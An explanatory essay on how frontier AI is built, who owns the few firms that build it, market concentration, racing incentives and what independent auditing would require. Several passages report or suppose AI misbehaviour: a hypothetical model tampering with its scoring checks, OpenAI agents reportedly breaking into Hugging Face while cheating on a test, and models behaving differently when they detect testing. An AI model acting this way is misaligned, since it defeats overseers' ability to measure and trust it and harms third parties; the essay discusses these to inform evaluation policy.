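# Control of frontier AI by a few commercial firms, and what independent auditing would require

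## How frontier AI is built and checked today

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026, these models can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A handful of companies, most of them run for profit, train such models, and each of these frontier developers decides largely for itself which risks are acceptable. Critics of this arrangement tend to want either more people, or different people, to control the technology, or outsiders to inspect the companies as they are. Judging either proposal requires knowing roughly how a model is built, who owns the firms that build it, and who tests it before release.

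### From chips to release

Work on a frontier model starts with compute, meaning the chips and computing time used to train and run it. Nvidia designs most of the specialised chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes them. Developers, or cloud companies that rent capacity to them, install the chips by the tens of thousands in data centres. The largest data centres draw about a gigawatt of electricity, roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor.

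Few other organisations could commit to spending as much on AI as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that the company spent almost $9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), citing the company's filing, puts its future commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for the same purposes. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, so the commitments equal about thirteen years of sales at that pace. Unless the contracts run for well over a decade, Anthropic will have to grow a great deal or find the money elsewhere.

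Next, the developer gathers data: web pages, books, computer code, licensed archives and, increasingly, text generated by other models. In pre-training, a program shows the model a passage from this data, has it predict the next word or word fragment, and adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers inside it) to make the right answer a little more likely. The program repeats this across trillions of words. The model's abilities emerge from this process rather than being programmed by hand, and the developer discovers them by testing, sometimes long after the run has ended.

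A pre-trained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Staff make it more useful through post-training. They show it examples of good answers, then let it attempt tasks, score the attempts and adjust its parameters towards whatever scored well. Improvements in ability increasingly come from this stage, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online article on that year's edition of an international scientific review. This makes models harder to check, because a test of the January version may be out of date by March.

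Staff then start using the model, often well before customers do. They have it write code and run experiments, frequently as an agent. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, and works through a task step by step without waiting for instructions.

The last step is release, when the developer can put the model in an app, sell access over the internet while keeping the parameters on its own servers, or publish the parameters for anyone to download and run. A model whose parameters are published is called an open-weight model. The developer can switch off a model on its own servers but can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

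Developers add safeguards at several stages. They train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor how customers use it. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes this layering as defence in depth, which aims to limit the damage when any single safeguard fails.

### The developers and their owners

The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Google, which makes the Gemini models, belongs to Alphabet, a listed company. Meta is also listed, but according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, holds super-voting shares, which carry more votes each than those the public can buy. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, is part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which went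 public in June 2026.

Ownership is more complicated at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025 that subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also requires its directors to consider a stated public purpose. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the shares at that date, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and investors held 47%.

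Those percentages are out of date. OpenAI has since closed a $122 billion funding round, in which Amazon committed up to $50 billion and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation* (2026). It reportedly raised a further $11 billion in November (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Whatever its percentage, the Foundation has special voting rights that let it appoint every director of the for-profit company and replace them at any time.

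Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, but its seven co-founders hold, through a company of their own, a single share with 50.1% of the votes, so all the other shareholders together cannot outvote them. A body of trustees called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* concludes that small investors can benefit if the price rises but don't have the final say.

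Large stakes don't give investors control of Anthropic either. According to The Tech Portal, Amazon and Google each hold stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Fortune (2026) put Google's share before the listing at roughly 14%, with a contractual cap of 15%.

Some of these owners are also suppliers or rivals of the companies they invest in. The chip companies AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia and TSMC joined Alphabet and Microsoft in buying $26 billion of Anthropic's stock in a private sale alongside the listing. Alphabet competes with Anthropic through Gemini. As part of Amazon's deal with OpenAI, OpenAI will use two gigawatts of computing capacity running on Amazon's Trainium chips.

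Chinese developers include Alibaba, which is a listed internet group, and DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund. Both have released open-weight models.

### Who tests the models, and who decides

The large American developers each publish a safety framework that specifies which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. A typical rule might require the company to have strong filters and strong protection against theft of the parameters before it releases a model that could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. Each company decides which dangers to cover and where to set the thresholds, and it can change both.

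Staff run evaluations to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. An evaluation tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards work. Testers usually give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. They might ask it to break into a practice server, give it an easy chance to cheat, or spend a day trying to talk it out of a refusal.

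Test results prove less than one would like. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results mean much outside the test setting. Models have also got better at noticing when they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching.

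Mallen still thinks the tests have taught researchers something. He sees fairly strong evidence that when today's systems cheat on a task, they are not doing it to serve a long-term goal. No one proposes relying on evaluations alone. According to a summary published by IISD, a sustainable-development institute, the 2026 edition of the international review pairs them with threat modelling (working out in advance how harm could come about) and incident reporting.

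Developers do most of this testing in-house. They also invite outside groups to run tests, mostly small nonprofits such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), and often report results in a document called a system card. NPR found that these cards can give little detail about how the testers got their results.

The developer then decides whether to release the model, since the US federal government does not license frontier models. At OpenAI, a Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board reviews how the company develops and deploys its models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the company's restructuring, writes that this committee "supposedly" has the power to halt a release. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Dario Amodei marked the listing by promising to pace training and deployment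 for "as long as is necessary" and not to bend to business or political pressure. He may well mean it, but at both companies the people who can stop a launch belong to the organisation that wants it to go ahead.

### Where an outsider could step in

Take an imagined model, Heron, and follow it through the stages above.

Before training, an outsider could examine only the plan for Heron: how large the training run will be, what data it will use, which abilities the developer expects and what the developer will do if they appear. The outsider could compare the plan with the safety framework and object, for example, that the developer has no way to stop thieves from copying a model as capable as the one it intends to build. Objections are cheap to act on at this point because the developer hasn't yet spent most of the money.

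An outsider could test the copies of Heron that the developer saves at intervals during training, but watching how staff score the model may be more useful. Suppose Heron earns credit whenever its code passes a set of automatic checks, and it learns to tamper with the checks. A tester who sees only the finished model would notice occasional odd cheating, while one who was present during training could trace it to the scoring. This requires an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access to a developer's systems and staff. Six METR researchers gained this kind of access at Anthropic in October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

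Heron then goes to the developer's own engineers, who let it work on company code and servers. It can do damage at this stage, before any customer has used it. OpenAI's internal agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Before the engineers get access, an outsider could check whether Heron stays inside the sealed environment where staff run it, and whether anyone would notice if it got out. A check that begins shortly before release is too late for this, because the engineers are already using the model.

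Outside evaluators still usually come in shortly before release, and they have little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine a model called Astra. It narrowed the scope of its work and ended up with four days. According to AEF-1, a standard that several evaluation groups have adopted voluntarily, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. If Heron's testers find something alarming on day four, the developer has hardly any time to fix it before the launch date, and customers are already waiting.

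The job changes again after an incident, for example if Heron broke into a supplier's network six months after launch while running an errand for a customer. METR proposes investigating such cases by examining transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The developer holds nearly all of that material. Under the voluntary arrangements of 2026, it also keeps considerable control over what outsiders can see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public.

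Before the second half of 2026, few people outside the field paid attention to how frontier AI was checked. Then AI agents attacked real business and government websites during tests, the heads of leading companies promised to let in independent auditors, and California enacted two laws on evaluators, as Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) pointed out that it was still undecided who would pay the evaluators and how much they would get to see.

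### Control and checking

In June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for spreading AI broadly instead of leaving it to a handful of companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). His post accompanied the company's filing for a stock-market listing. Many of his critics would agree with that aim but dispute whether OpenAI is an example of it. Proposals about who should control AI development would change who owns the developers, how many of them there are, or who gets to use the models and the compute.

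The main proposal for checking whoever controls frontier AI is the third-party audit, which leaves ownership unchanged. In an audit, an outside body uses non-public information to compare a developer's safety claims and practices with a standard.

Control of Heron's developer and outside scrutiny of it can change separately. If a court split the company in two, or a government bought it, the same engineers might go on writing the safety framework and grading their own tests, and outsiders would have seen nothing new. If twenty auditors instead worked inside the intact company and published what they found, the public would learn far more about Heron, but the company would still decide whether to build a successor, what to charge and which customers to turn away. So a firm could pass every audit and still dominate its market, and a small cooperative with no market power could release something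 dangerous because nobody had tested it properly.

The two questions overlap in places. If a bad audit could legally stop Heron's release, the auditor, or the regulator behind it, would have some control over that release. Concentration also makes checking harder. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that evaluators work in such a rush because the companies "have all the bargaining power". With so few developers to study, an evaluator who refuses one company's terms loses access to a large part of the field.

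## What it means for a few firms to dominate AI

Critics of the frontier developers use "dominance" to mean the ability of a few firms to decide what AI to build, on what terms and at what risk, without effective challenge. These critics often have different concerns. An antitrust lawyer will usually look at a company's share of sales. The founder of a start-up that can't get chips cares about control of inputs (chips, cloud capacity, data, skilled people and capital). An academic may resent the companies' influence over research and over the rules that govern them. Someone who has never paid for an AI product can still object that the companies alone decide on risks that fall on everyone else.

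A company can have any one of these without the others, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the rest.

### Sales, inputs, influence and authority over risk

OpenAI had the largest share of spending on generative AI in late 2023, at 39%, according to *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), a study of the market's economics. It had much less control over its inputs. OpenAI could not have served its customers without the data centres of Microsoft, its exclusive cloud provider, which went on to develop competing models.

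Nvidia offered some models, but its strength lay in chips. Wells Fargo estimated in February 2024 that Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the chips on which developers train most models. That estimate is old, and Nvidia has since gained a competitor. Google announced in April 2026 that it would sell its own AI chips directly to selected outside customers, according to Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost*.

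A firm can also gain influence without selling its models. Meta gave away its Llama models, so they added nothing to the spending figures, but researchers and other companies built on them. Meta could afford this because it earns its money from advertising.

Companies influence research largely by employing the people who do it. Korinek and Vipra report that the share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022. Their data end before the boom that ChatGPT set off. All the leading developers they list as of late 2024 were businesses, although a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. Before ChatGPT, these businesses published a good deal about how they built their models. They have disclosed less since, so a university researcher may not know how the best models work, let alone have the money to train one.

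A company can also influence rules without lobbying. None of the leading developers is based in the EU, and strict rules might drive them away. Google and Anthropic both released early models later in Europe than elsewhere. Legislators who remember this may write softer laws than they otherwise would.

Authority over risk requires less than any other form of dominance. A laboratory with forty staff and some rented chips could train a model that is very good at finding flaws in hospital software, then publish the parameters. Its staff would have decided, alone, that hospitals will face this danger, even if the laboratory had no sales, no scarce inputs and no contact with politicians. By contrast, a drug company might make 90% of the sales of some type of medicine and still need a regulator's approval before it could sell a new one.

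### Why costs favour large developers

Much of the expense of a frontier model comes before the first sale. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion to train a model and $20 a year on chips and electricity for each customer. The average cost per customer is $120 with ten million customers and $30 with a hundred million. At a price of $40, the larger firm makes $1 billion a year, while a rival with an equally good model and ten million customers loses $800 million.

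The developer can also spread the training cost over many products. The same model can plan holidays, check computer code and, after some fine-tuning (further training on examples from one field), help a hospital with its records. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training run, so a firm with a general model can enter a new field cheaply.

Training frontier models has also become more expensive. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the compute used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, and another that spending on compute for frontier systems had roughly tripled every year. At that rate, a training run in 2030 would cost about $350 billion. This figure is not a literal forecast, since no sector can outgrow the whole economy forever, but even three years of growth at that pace would multiply the cost of entry by about thirty.

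The claim that extra users cost little has held up less well. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $1 for 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of output, which Korinek and Vipra thought was close to its own cost. At that price, a 500-token chat reply cost half a cent, while a long agent job that produced ten million tokens would have cost $100. Prices have changed since, but agents still use far more compute than chat does. A developer that must keep buying chips as its customers use its models more gains less from size than a film studio would.

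User data probably helps the leader only a little. Users' questions and corrections can become training data, which improves the model and attracts more users. But Korinek and Vipra don't think this is the main source of improvement, and they cite work by the economist Joshua Gans in which lagging firms benefit more than the leader if the gains from additional data shrink quickly enough. A ChatGPT user also gains little when a neighbour joins, unlike a Facebook user. The leader may benefit more from habit, because people tend to stay with the product they know.

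Skilled researchers want to work on the best models, and only a few employers can afford the chips to train those models, so a newcomer has to pay extra to lure researchers away. Large companies have also hired whole teams from start-ups without buying the firm. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, an AI developer, in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal.

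Most developers also depend on much larger cloud companies. Often, as in Amazon's deal with OpenAI, the cloud company invests in the developer, and the developer agrees to use its computers. Both get something they need. A company that owns both the chips and the model, as Google does, avoids paying a supplier's profit margin on top of its own, which may lower prices for customers. But the cloud company could later favour its own models, or raise the price of computing for a developer it has come to see as a rival.

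### What a lasting monopoly would take

For all these advantages, nobody had a monopoly when Korinek and Vipra examined the market in November 2024. Sixteen developers had produced models better than the original GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and the best few were close substitutes. A public leaderboard scored them with the Elo system from chess, under which model A beats model B with probability

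P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)),

where Δ is the gap between their scores. OpenAI's best model led Google's by 37 points, so users would prefer its answer about 55% of the time, which is not much better than a coin toss.

When products are this similar, sellers undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of serving one more customer. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and the AI market seemed close to it. The cost of the same amount of output from OpenAI's models had fallen by 92% in under twenty months.

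Customers benefit from such a price war, but the sellers don't recover the cost of training. Korinek and Vipra compare the situation with online platforms in the early 2000s, when many firms lost money for years, most gave up, and the survivors later earned monopoly profits. Low prices are therefore weak evidence that the market will stay competitive, since a price war may drive out all but one or two firms.

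How many developers the market can support depends partly on how fast costs grow compared with the market. Suppose customers together pay $100 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and each developer has to spend $20 billion a year to keep up. Five developers can break even. If the cost of keeping up triples while the market doubles, only three can. If the cost triples and the market quadruples, six can. Korinek and Vipra don't claim to know which will grow faster.

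They also describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the developer with the best internal model can use it to write code for the next one, finish sooner and pull further ahead. Google was already producing more than a quarter of its new code with AI in 2024. The loop leads to monopoly only if progress doesn't get harder too quickly. If each improvement takes twice as much work as the last, and the better model makes staff only one and a half times as fast, the leader slows down and the others catch up. In the extreme case, a model improves itself without human help, and the first developer with such a model leaves everyone else behind.

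A company that already dominated chips or cloud computing could also create a monopoly in frontier AI by buying one developer, or merely favouring it, and withholding chips or computing power from the others.

### Putting a number on concentration

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of the market. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. A market of a hundred firms with 1% each scores 100, and a market with only one firm scores 10,000, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains.

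If five developers had 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10% of sales in a market, its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared market shares, would be 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250. The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *2023 Merger Guidelines* presume that a merger between competitors is illegal if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. The previous guidelines, from 2010, set those thresholds at 2,500 and 200, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024).

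The five developers are above the current threshold, but that is not illegal, because the presumption applies only to mergers. If the two smallest merged, the index would rise by 2 × 15 × 10 = 300, and the deal would be presumed illegal under both sets of guidelines. JD Supra's *What You Need to Know* describes another test in the 2023 guidelines, for mergers that create a firm with more than 30% of the market, but this merged firm would have only 25%.

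Now suppose all five developers buy their chips in a market where one supplier has 80% and two others have 10% each.

| Invented market | Shares (%) | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers | 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 | 2,250 |
| The same market after the two smallest merge | 30, 25, 25, 20 | 2,550 |
| Chip suppliers | 80, 10, 10 | 6,600 |

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. The result is about 4.4 for the developers and 1.5 for the chip suppliers. A customer choosing among five brands would have little idea how much they all relied on one supplier.

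The result depends heavily on who counts as a separate firm. In the 2023 spending figures, OpenAI had 39%, Microsoft had 30% from products that ran on OpenAI's models, and Google had 7%. Together they contribute 2,470 points to the index if OpenAI and Microsoft count as separate firms, and 4,810 if they count as one firm with 69%.

The index also depends on how widely the market is defined. If the five invented developers also compete with ordinary software and human services, and together hold only half of that wider market, with thousands of tiny sellers holding the rest, each developer's share halves and the index drops to about 560. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, repeats the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration alone is not a reliable measure of market power. A firm may have a large share because it is better at the job.

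A single number can't describe concentration across the whole AI industry. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) sorts the industry's business relationships into six layers: capital, hardware, infrastructure, data, research and models. Analysts could calculate a concentration index for most of these layers, but none would show who decides whether a dangerous model goes on sale.

### Spending and rivalry

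Capital spending is the clearest evidence of concentration. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), an investor's running tally, reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta put more than $210 billion into long-lived assets, mostly chips and data centres, in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, up from $410 billion in 2025. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts the 2026 total at nearly three times the 2024 level.

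Amazon and Microsoft are in that group mainly because they rent computers to others, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The spending is therefore better evidence of who controls the inputs than of who makes the best models.

The four firms are straining to sustain their spending. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over a year. Alphabet lost about $500 billion of market value in one day after its results disappointed investors. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Meta plans to issue $95 billion of securities with support from Nvidia and two other chipmakers. Nvidia would in effect be helping a customer pay for Nvidia's own chips.

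Newcomers can still enter if they are rich enough. The best example is SpaceXAI, then called xAI, which had one of the three best models within seventeen months of its founding in 2023. But staying among the leaders has become very expensive. Finance.ua reports that SpaceX has budgeted $88.1 billion of investment for 2026 and $278 billion for data centres in 2027.

Competition between models looks much more open. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many test results into a capabilities index. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and by the middle of 2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have been only about four months behind the leading closed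 models since January 2026.

The economist Brad DeLong uses the same index to argue, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, that this is no longer a winner-take-all market if the top model's edge over the rest really has shrunk from 26% to 6%.

He may be right about models, but companies may have led for longer than seven weeks at a time, because that figure is per model and a model's lead also ends when its own developer replaces it. Some of the leads may also have been too small to matter. Epoch AI cautions that scores can shift slightly as new results come in, and that developers can tune models to do well on particular tests. More importantly, the feedback loop that Korinek and Vipra worry about runs on models inside the companies, so a developer could be well ahead in private for months before any public ranking showed it.

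### Whether five fierce rivals can dominate

Suppose the five invented developers compete hard. They cut prices every few months and keep overtaking one another. None of them dominates sales, and a customer who dislikes one can switch to another.

If all five firms need the same chip supplier and the same few cloud companies, control of inputs may be as tight as ever, but held by those suppliers. Together, the five have a great deal of influence over research, since a scientist who leaves one for better equipment will probably join another. Their influence over rules depends on the issue, since they might agree about a law on liability but disagree about one on open-weight models.

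Competition among these firms helps least with their authority over risk. It protects customers because they can leave, but much of the danger from frontier AI is an externality, meaning that it falls on people who had no part in the decision. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, buying AI from another developer would not have protected Hugging Face. Splitting one developer into five would give five sets of executives the power to take such risks, and competition may tempt each of them to take fewer precautions.

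Competition between developers is a good reason to doubt that any single company controls the pace of AI. On Epoch's figures, a developer that holds back its best model for two months of extra tests could easily lose the lead to one that doesn't. This pressure is less convincing as a defence of a few firms' dominance, since each company still chooses whether to release its own model, and the people who would bear the consequences can't overrule it.

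## The case against control by profit-driven firms

Critics usually argue only part of the case against leaving frontier AI to profit-driven firms. The whole argument has four premises:

1. A few firms take decisions whose risks fall on everyone.
2. Profit and rivalry push these firms to take more risk than the public would accept.
3. The firms' internal checks give way under that pressure.
4. Other arrangements would do better.

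The conclusion depends on all four premises. Someone who accepts the first three but doubts the last has reason to criticize the companies but not to replace them.

Different groups make different parts of this case. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, argues mainly that too few firms make the decisions. Safety researchers were modelling the effects of rivalry by 2013, and in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies said that competition discourages any one company from slowing down. Critics of Anthropic's safety policy say that internal checks weaken under pressure. State legislators, and to some extent Anthropic itself, want outsiders to make some of the decisions.

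### A few firms decide for everyone

In *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI*, Myers West, AI Now's managing director and a former adviser at the Federal Trade Commission, argues that a few firms control both the inputs to AI and the direction of research. She adds that, without coordinated regulation, these firms have largely set their own standards. The argument against them requires only that they have authority over risk, one of the kinds of dominance described earlier, and they plainly do.

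In *Who Will Control AI?*, written for Americans for Financial Reform, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, Renta (2025) argues that control is in even fewer hands than "a few firms" suggests. She points out that Zuckerberg has over 60% of the votes at Meta, and that recent changes to company law in Delaware and Texas protect insiders from other shareholders. If she is right, a pension fund with billions invested in these companies has little more say over their risks than someone who owns no shares.

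Defenders of concentration can accept all this and still see it as an advantage, because a regulator can get to know five companies much better than five hundred. The US government showed in the summer of 2026 how quickly it can intervene when there are only a few developers. Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

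But a company that is easy to oversee may still have nobody overseeing it properly. Nolan writes that the administration imposed these restrictions with few rules and little transparency. The objection also rests on the premise that a few firms make the decisions, and adds only that somebody could supervise them. This claim is the best supported of the four.

### Why a firm might not slow down

A hypothetical developer could hold back its next model for a year. Waiting would cost it $20 billion in expected profit and avert $100 billion in expected public harm (the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability). The firm itself would bear $5 billion of that harm, through losses such as lawsuits and departing customers.

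Waiting would cost the firm $20 billion in profit and save it $5 billion, so it goes ahead. Everyone together would have been $80 billion better off if the firm had waited. The true figure would be higher if some of the lost profit went to rivals, and lower if customers went without a useful product.

This can happen even if the executives worry a good deal about the other $95 billion, because it never appears in the firm's accounts. On these numbers, the firm waits only if it bears more than a fifth of the harm or if waiting costs it less than $5 billion.

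Making the firm legally liable for all the harm it causes may not deter it from taking the worst risks, because it can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose the $100 billion represents a 1% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, and the firm is worth $1 trillion. Even under perfect liability, the firm's expected loss would be only $10 billion, so it would still go ahead.

The alternative is to make waiting cheaper. Much of the $20 billion might come from customers who would leave for a competitor. If every competitor also waited, the delay might cost the firm only $4 billion, and it would wait out of self-interest alone.

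Many people inside the companies believe something like this. On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others published "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

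Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing, whatever the others do, yet all would prefer that everyone slow down.

The letter is useful evidence because the signatories have experienced the pressure first-hand, though they are a small minority of staff. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces a count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that puts them at 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind, using staff totals from LinkedIn. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, so it was not a revolt against management. Companies can also use pressure from rivals as a convenient excuse for moving fast.

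The signatories blame competition and don't mention profit. This affects the choice of remedy, because a nonprofit or government laboratory in the same race would face much of the same pressure.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled how much damage rivalry alone could do when n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

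A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If all the teams have the same level of safety and one of them cuts its own by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so the cut gains it εse/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous for nothing, at a cost of ε/n. No team wants to change its choice when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

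s = μ / (en),

or at s = 1 if the formula gives a number above 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and five teams choose s = 0.2. The risk of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

The paper has a different formula for teams that know their own capability but nobody else's. Here are some cases calculated from both:

| What each team knows | μ | e | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
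|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Nothing | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 1 | 0.5 | 56% | 72% |
| Its own capability | 6 | 0.5 | 2.1% | 0.5% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but in the last row five teams are safer than two. When capabilities are private and μ is high, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

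Information can also increase the risk, because a team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. For two teams with μ = 2 and e = 1, the risk is zero if neither team knows any team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that only one team can win. A team that could do well in second place would have less reason to take risks. The top model on Epoch AI's index has typically led for only about seven weeks, which doesn't look like a winner-take-all race, though the feedback loop described earlier could turn it into one.

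The model also assumes that teams move faster by skipping precautions. Skipping a month of testing before release does save time, but some safety work makes a product better, since customers don't want an agent that deletes their files. When μ is high, skill matters more than skipping precautions, and the race is much safer. The teams in the model also can't make agreements or inspect one another. If they could, they might all choose more safety than any of them would choose alone.

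This model has no outside public. Each team counts the disaster as a total loss for itself but still cuts corners because it is afraid of losing. In the $20 billion example, the firm goes ahead because other people bear most of the harm. A real developer can be afraid of losing and also leave most of the harm to others.

### What profit and reputation can do

Amodei (2026) gives the best answer to these objections in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company takes better precautions and others copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few recruits have told them about it.

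Profit, or the prospect of it, also pays for safety work on a scale that few nonprofits could afford. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 others.

Investors may even reward caution. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and its shares opened about 7% higher, a gain of roughly $90 billion for a company worth around $1.3 trillion. The invented developer would wait if it expected even a fifth of that gain from doing so.

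A single morning's share price is weak evidence, though. Over the preceding weekend, people in the industry had shared unconfirmed rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and some buyers may have been responding to those instead. A poor reputation among safety advocates also did not keep investors away. Days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The company then raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

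Reputation works best on conduct that outsiders can see. A recruit can compare published safety policies but can't tell whether a company skipped an internal test. Amodei himself calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". He also admits that his strategy works better for a leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

So profit and rivalry tend to encourage too much risk, but the strength of that tendency depends on how dangerous the models are. If waiting averted only $10 billion of harm instead of $100 billion, it would still cost $20 billion, and the public would have little reason to want the delay. People who disagree about the companies' incentives often disagree about how much harm waiting would avert.

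### Anthropic's broken pause pledge

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. The idea of pausing had support among experts at the time. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

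The policy had some success. Anthropic (2026) credits it with pushing staff to build better filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

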